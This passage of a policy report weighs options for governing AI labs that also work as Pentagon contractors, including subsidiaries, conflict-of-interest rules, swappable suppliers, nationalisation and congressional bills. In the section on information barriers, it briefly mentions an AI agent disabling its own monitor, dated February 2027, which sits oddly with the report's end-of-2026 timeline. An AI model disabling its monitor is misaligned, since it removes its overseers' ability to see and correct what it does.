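The subsidiary would help most with oversight. Its directors, who would have security clearances, could discuss a classified operation that managers may not be allowed to mention to the parent's board. A hospital that is a customer of the lab would also have some assurance that the lab's military staff could not read the hospital's records.

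Choosing the directors would be difficult. A special security agreement protects the Pentagon from a foreign owner, so it makes sense for the Pentagon to approve the directors. A lab's subsidiary would also have to protect the public from misuse by the Pentagon, and directors who needed the Pentagon's approval might hesitate to refuse its requests. Anthropic's trust, or the attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's foundation, could nominate the directors instead, and the Pentagon would check only that they can keep secrets. But the government could still block a nominee by denying a clearance, and courts rarely review those decisions.

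### What a subsidiary would still share with its parent

Unlike BAE's American subsidiary, which can design and build its own products, a lab's subsidiary would depend on its parent for the model. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). A subsidiary that earned $100 million a year from the Pentagon could not cover that cost.

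Even if a lab moved its military contract to a subsidiary, the parent would still train the model and decide how each new version behaves. The D.C. Circuit's majority considered this influence a good enough reason to exclude Anthropic. The subsidiary could fine-tune its own copy of the weights without the parent's help, which might reassure the Pentagon. But the copy would keep any flaws from the parent's training and would soon fall behind the public model.

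An information barrier could also hinder the disclosure of faults. Suppose the engineer who found the agent disabling its monitor on 1 February 2027 worked for the subsidiary. A barrier like the one around a foreign-owned contractor would keep the engineer from warning the parent, whose public model may have the same fault. To avoid this, the lab would need a few cleared safety staff who worked for both companies, and an agreement on how quickly the Pentagon must approve an unclassified description of a fault. Those staff would weaken the separation, but without them the lab's civilian customers would be worse off than if it had no subsidiary.

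The parent would also keep its financial interest. Under Delaware law, the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary are generally expected to serve the parent, unless an agreement changes this. Even if proxy holders controlled the subsidiary, officials could threaten the parent's civilian business, as they threatened Anthropic's in February 2026. The Pentagon would have no reason to spare the parent just because the refusal came from a different board.

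Selling the subsidiary would separate the businesses more fully. Northrop Grumman sold its advisory business, TASC, for $1.65 billion in 2009, after Congress ordered stricter rules on conflicts of interest. But the lab would still collect licence fees as long as the buyer used its models. Separation would therefore help with supervising staff and protecting secrets, but would do much less to settle disputes over which model to release or what the military may do with it.

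### Conflict-of-interest rules for labs that advise on risk

US procurement rules already cover contractors whose other business might bias their work or give them an unfair advantage. Since 1995, the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress and hears complaints from losing bidders, has distinguished three types of organisational conflict of interest. All three could arise at an AI lab, although the rules were not written for AI labs.

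| Type of conflict | How it could arise at a lab | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Biased ground rules: a company helps to define what the government will buy | A lab comments on the Pentagon's AI strategy and recommends a defence that it sells | Bar the lab from competing for that contract |
| Impaired objectivity: a company judges its own products or a rival's | A lab assesses how dangerous its next model will be | Give the assessment to someone else |
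| Unequal access to information: a company learns something on one contract that helps it to win another | A lab receives mission briefings and test data that its rivals do not | Put up an information barrier, or give every bidder the same information |

The 2025 prototype agreements obtained by The Intercept come close to all three, since the labs advise on strategy, forecast risks and may receive Pentagon briefings while selling models. For example, a lab might warn that hostile hackers will soon have AI capable of breaking into military networks, and the Pentagon might respond by buying the lab's model to find the weaknesses first. The warning may well be correct, as Anthropic's warning about Mythos largely was. But the lab profits from the sale, and if it also tests whether the model works, it is judging its own product.

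An information barrier helps only with unequal access to information. Advisers who never meet the sales staff still know which advice would benefit their employer. The Government Accountability Office has therefore treated such barriers as nearly irrelevant when a company's objectivity is in doubt, and a defence subsidiary would have the same problem.

The rules do not automatically cover prototype agreements, so the Pentagon would have to write them into the contracts. They also make an exception for development work, because the companies that know a technology best almost unavoidably have an advantage in selling it. Labs could reasonably cite that exception. Banning them from giving advice would also deprive the Pentagon of early warnings about unreleased models.

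The Pentagon could ask labs for test results and warnings but leave the recommendations to people with no product to sell. The Air Force reached a similar compromise on missiles. In the 1950s it relied on Ramo-Wooldridge for technical direction, and in 1958 that company merged with a manufacturer. Members of Congress and rival companies objected to its double role, and in 1960 the Air Force helped set up the non-profit Aerospace Corporation, which sold no missiles.

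A lab's own advisers could also have conflicts of interest. Anthropic (2025) said the members of its national-security advisory council would help identify uses for its models and support the development of industry standards. Advisers who do both could favour standards that suit Anthropic's products. The procurement rules govern contractors' relations with the government and might not cover this, so Anthropic would need its own policy, such as keeping members who look for new uses out of standards work.

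### Interchangeable suppliers

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose making each model a part that the military can replace. They identify five ways in which a supplier can gain influence over military decisions without giving any orders:

- It builds limits on use into the model or the contract.
- An update changes the model's answers or refusals.
- It can threaten to withdraw the service.
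- It knows why the model refused a request, and the customer does not.
- Military staff gradually adapt their habits to what the model will and won't do.

One proposal is a layer of government-owned software between the models and the people who use them. The software would choose a model for each task, convert its answer to a standard format and check the answer against the government's limits. It would also record which model and version produced the answer. A designated person would have to approve any action with serious consequences. If one supplier withdrew or changed its terms, the software would send the work to another.

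This would ease the conflict over access. The Pentagon would have less reason to punish a supplier for refusing a use, because the refusal would not deprive it of a capability. *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Schneier on Security, 2026) favours leaving both sides free to choose whom they deal with, subject to the long-standing contracting rules, and this would come closer to that position. It would also partly answer the complaint in an April 2026 Fortune commentary that the Pentagon buys access to AI but does not control it.

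The records could also improve oversight. If one had been attached to the false report about the Chinese ship, officers could have seen that its central claim came from a chatbot.

Models are hard to swap in practice. The Pentagon needed more than six months to move its classified work off Claude, and testers would have to check every replacement on every important task. Wei and Shu report no experiments testing their design, and they withhold parts of it as proprietary, so other researchers can assess only the outline.

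The design also has a safety drawback. If any model can do the job, the Pentagon can pick the supplier with the fewest limits for each task. Wei and Shu would answer that the state, not the supplier, should set limits on military action. That is reasonable if somebody outside the chain of command can read the records and enforce the limits. Otherwise the design would remove the supplier's weak check without replacing it.

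### A clearinghouse between labs and agencies

The Frontier Security Institute, an affiliate of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, is trying to become a go-between for labs and the federal government. According to its *Frontier AI Meets National Security*, the institute gathers findings from several labs, removes the labs' names and puts the results in a form officials can use. It is also working with Scale AI, a data company, on a way to test models on national-security tasks, and with George Mason University on a week-long course for officials.

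The institute says it exists because competing labs risk breaking antitrust law if they exchange findings directly, labs are reluctant to speak publicly about threats that their own systems reveal, and agencies lack the expertise to keep up with new models. Ball (2025) makes a similar point about antitrust in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* and thinks either a government or private body could act as the go-between.

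The legal obstacle may be smaller than the institute suggests, since members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Labs may sometimes withhold a finding because it is embarrassing or valuable, and a clearinghouse can reduce the embarrassment by removing names.

Anonymity has two drawbacks, though. There are so few frontier labs that an official could often guess the source of a report. An official who could not guess would not know whether the warning came from a lab that was selling the remedy. The clearinghouse could solve the second problem by stating whether the source has a commercial interest, without naming the source. It would also have to manage its own conflicts of interest, since Scale AI sells services to the Pentagon and Meta owns almost half of Scale AI.

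The proposal mainly makes disclosure to the government easier. A bank or hospital would learn of a fault only if the clearinghouse also published warnings. In aviation, American pilots have been able since 1976 to report mistakes and near-misses to NASA instead of the regulator that could punish them. NASA removes their names and publishes the lessons. An AI clearinghouse could do the same with faults in public models, but it would still need the Pentagon's permission to pass on anything classified.

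### A government laboratory run by a company

Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. The government owns it, but a contractor manages and staffs it. In 1949 President Truman asked AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone system, to take on the job. AT&T ran Sandia through its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, until 1993 and took no profit.

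Under a similar arrangement for AI, the government would own a data centre and a copy of a model's weights, and lab staff with security clearances would run both. The Pentagon would not have to worry about the lab withdrawing the model. Government scientists could examine the weights, and the lab's staff could see how people used the model, which Anthropic's staff never could. The lab would make no profit, so it would also have less reason to encourage military uses.

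The main weakness of the AT&T analogy is that the government's model would be closely related to the one in the consumer app, whereas AT&T's telephone customers used nothing that resembled a bomb component. The two models could still share a fault, and secrecy could still delay a warning about it. The lab's limits on military use might also disappear, because the government would own its copy.

Giving up profit also did not remove every conflict of interest at AT&T. Four months before Truman's request, the Justice Department had sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Pentagon later urged the department not to break up the company, citing its defence work, and a 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric. The settlement also benefited the public by making AT&T license its transistor patents without royalties, which helped new chipmakers such as Texas Instruments, as *When AI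 Labs Become Defense Contractors* notes. But a lab that worked for the Pentagon without profit today might expect help with an investigation into its consumer business.

A more limited proposal would strengthen oversight by having the government test frontier models while the labs continue to operate them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal legislation, suggests using a national laboratory's special powers over hiring and pay to recruit the testers.

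### Degrees of state control

Governments can take control of a lab without buying it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects American control to grow in stages. The government would first use tests and reports to find out what the labs are building, then decide who may use the most powerful models. After that, secret work would become part of a lab's normal business, and the government would get priority use of the lab's capacity in a crisis. Outright nationalisation would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred.

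Parts of this have already happened. In June 2026, officials had to approve OpenAI's first customers for GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity* (O'Brien, 2026). The Cairo Review mentions reports from the same month that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks.

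Few people openly call for a government takeover of the labs. The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* reports that Sam Altman raised the possibility in early March while calling for a debate about whether elected governments or private companies should have more power over AI. He concluded that closer partnership might be necessary. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which the Cairo Review interprets as planning for an emergency. President Trump has shown interest in the government owning stakes in the labs, and it already owns part of the chipmaker Intel.

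The argument for nationalisation is that an elected government would decide on release and access, and no private company could obstruct it. But it would be very expensive. At its share price on 20 November, Anthropic alone was worth about $1.5 trillion, well above the US defence request of $892.6 billion for 2026. The president would also probably need Congress, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. Researchers might also leave. According to the Cairo Review, this risk helps explain why China, which has far more power over its companies, steers its labs instead of seizing them.

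Nationalisation would also worsen the conflict between the roles in one respect, because the government would be owner, regulator and military customer at once, and would hold the private conversations of everyone who used the chatbot. A minority stake would create a milder conflict, because the government would profit from a company whose products it was supposed to test. Supporters can reply that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. That reply would be stronger if voters could read the contracts and the test results.

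### Regulating the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that safety laws should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. A law might cover any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research each year. They developed the idea before the Pentagon dispute and without hybrid labs in mind, but it suits such labs well.

The main argument for regulating companies based on their total spending is that a model's technical features are a poor guide to its danger. California's failed bill SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> mathematical operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released an early version of o1 and the smaller o1-mini, which improved their answers by spending more time on each question. o1-mini beat many larger models at programming but almost certainly fell below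 the threshold. A company's total spending is harder to disguise and less likely to become irrelevant when training methods change.

The benefit with a hybrid lab is that a regulator could examine everything the company does, including a government version of a model that the lab describes as a small modification or says it never deployed publicly. The law would have to count a parent and its subsidiaries together, or a lab could move its military work into a company too small for the law to cover.

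Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the developers would have to do. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes many of the requirements. Its plan covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model above the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, so it combines the two approaches. The government would set minimum standards for safety frameworks, and examiners would check each lab continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. The duties would apply to covered models "regardless of who is using them or where".

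That wording appears to include the Pentagon. But an examiner would need a clearance and a legal right to access a classified network, and the Pentagon would probably resist both. Even without them, the examiner could ask the lab which safeguards it had removed from its government version and why. The answers would tell the examiner more than the public knows now.

Sceptics might also doubt that one part of the government can be trusted to regulate a supplier that another part needs, so the plan involves judges. Officials could halt a dangerous model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The restrictions on Anthropic's Fable in June 2026 lasted 18 days; under the plan, officials would have had to ask a court within three days to extend them.

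Ball's framework relies on private bodies that the government would authorise to certify labs. A lab that volunteered for certification would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. This might appeal to a lab worried about claims from consumers, but it is less of an incentive for military work, where secrecy already keeps most potential plaintiffs from learning that they have a case.

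### Limits set by Congress

If Congress prohibited certain uses of AI, an "any lawful use" clause would no longer permit them. The Pentagon could keep its clause, and every supplier would have the same limits without having to negotiate its own. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in DefenseScoop in March 2026 that the government's designation of Anthropic was a warning to companies to cooperate on its terms "or risk being treated as a national security threat." A law would reduce that risk by settling the limits that labs and the Pentagon now dispute.

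Several bills would set rules for the military's use of AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 17 March that would prohibit three uses, which her office lists in its summary, *AI Guardrails Act* (2026). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a stricter bill on 2 June, described in her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon’s Use Of Artificial* (2026). On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which included its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

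| Bill | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | No lethal force without human judgement and supervision, though the Secretary can sign a waiver | No AI monitoring without a legal basis specific to the person | AI may not launch or detonate them |
| Gillibrand | No offensive weapons that are fully autonomous | No mass domestic surveillance | AI may not launch or target them |
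| Senate committee | Allowed, with human supervision, a way to stop the weapon and realistic testing | Less specific than the rival Democratic bills | AI may not decide to launch or detonate them, but may help with targeting |

These differences affect whether the analyst described earlier could search purchased phone records. Slotkin's bill would probably forbid the search, because the analyst has no legal basis for suspecting each phone's owner. Under Gillibrand's bill, that might depend on whether a single search counts as "mass" surveillance. The committee's text is the least likely to settle the question, although it had the best chance of becoming law.

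The committee's text is more detailed on weapons. Operators would have to be able to take manual control, and systems would have to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near-misses in one place, which would help its own staff learn from them. But the text gives much of the testing to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose budget the Pentagon had asked to cut by two-thirds.

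The Pentagon says its guidelines already rule out mass surveillance and autonomous decisions to kill, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. If so, putting those limits into law would restrict it little now, and would stop a future Secretary from changing them unilaterally. Slotkin's bill would still let the Secretary make exceptions on weapons by personally approving them in writing. congress.wiki, a site that summarises legislation, warns that classified annexes to the required notices could hide important details from the public.

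Enforcing a legal ban also requires someone to detect violations. A lab that cannot see the military's prompts would not know that an analyst had broken the law, and neither would the people whose records were analysed. These bills cover only the Pentagon, so a police force or an immigration agency could still buy the same data and analyse it with a commercial model.

Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected the committee's starting text to include her limits, and she took this as a sign of bipartisan support (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*). The Republican majority accepted limits, though the Arms Control Association traces most of the wording to a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) notes that the full House had passed its own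 version of the defence bill by mid-October. On 8 December, the date of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), it was still unclear whether the committee's limits would become law.

### How the proposals compare

Many of the proposals are compatible. For example, Congress could set limits on use while the Pentagon made its suppliers easier to replace and a regulator examined the labs. The proposals do least to solve the problem of warning civilian customers about a fault discovered in secret.

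| Proposal | Origin | Release | Access | Disclosure | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence subsidiary | Analogy with foreign-owned contractors | Little effect, since the parent trains the model | Little effect, since officials can still pressure the parent | Worse, unless safety staff can cross the barrier | Better, if cleared directors are independent |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Existing rules for other contractors | Little effect | Fairer choice of suppliers | Little effect | Better, since people with nothing to sell assess the risks |
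| Interchangeable suppliers | Proposed for military AI | Little effect | Safer for a lab to refuse, but its limits matter less | Little effect | Better records, if outsiders can read them |
| Clearinghouse | Proposed for AI labs | Earlier warnings for officials | Little effect | Better for agencies, but not for customers | Some help with testing |
| Government-owned laboratory | Analogy with Sandia | No effect on public models | The military no longer needs the lab's permission | Secrecy remains | Better for government scientists, but not for the public |
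| Nationalisation | Discussed for AI labs | The government decides | The government decides | Depends on the government | Worse, since owner, customer and regulator are the same |
| Regulating the developer | Proposed for AI labs | Minimum standards for a lab's models | Little effect | Reports can cover the whole company | Better, if examiners can enter classified networks |
| Limits set by Congress | Bills for military AI | Little effect | The same limits for every supplier | Some help inside the Pentagon | Clearer rules for courts and inspectors to enforce |
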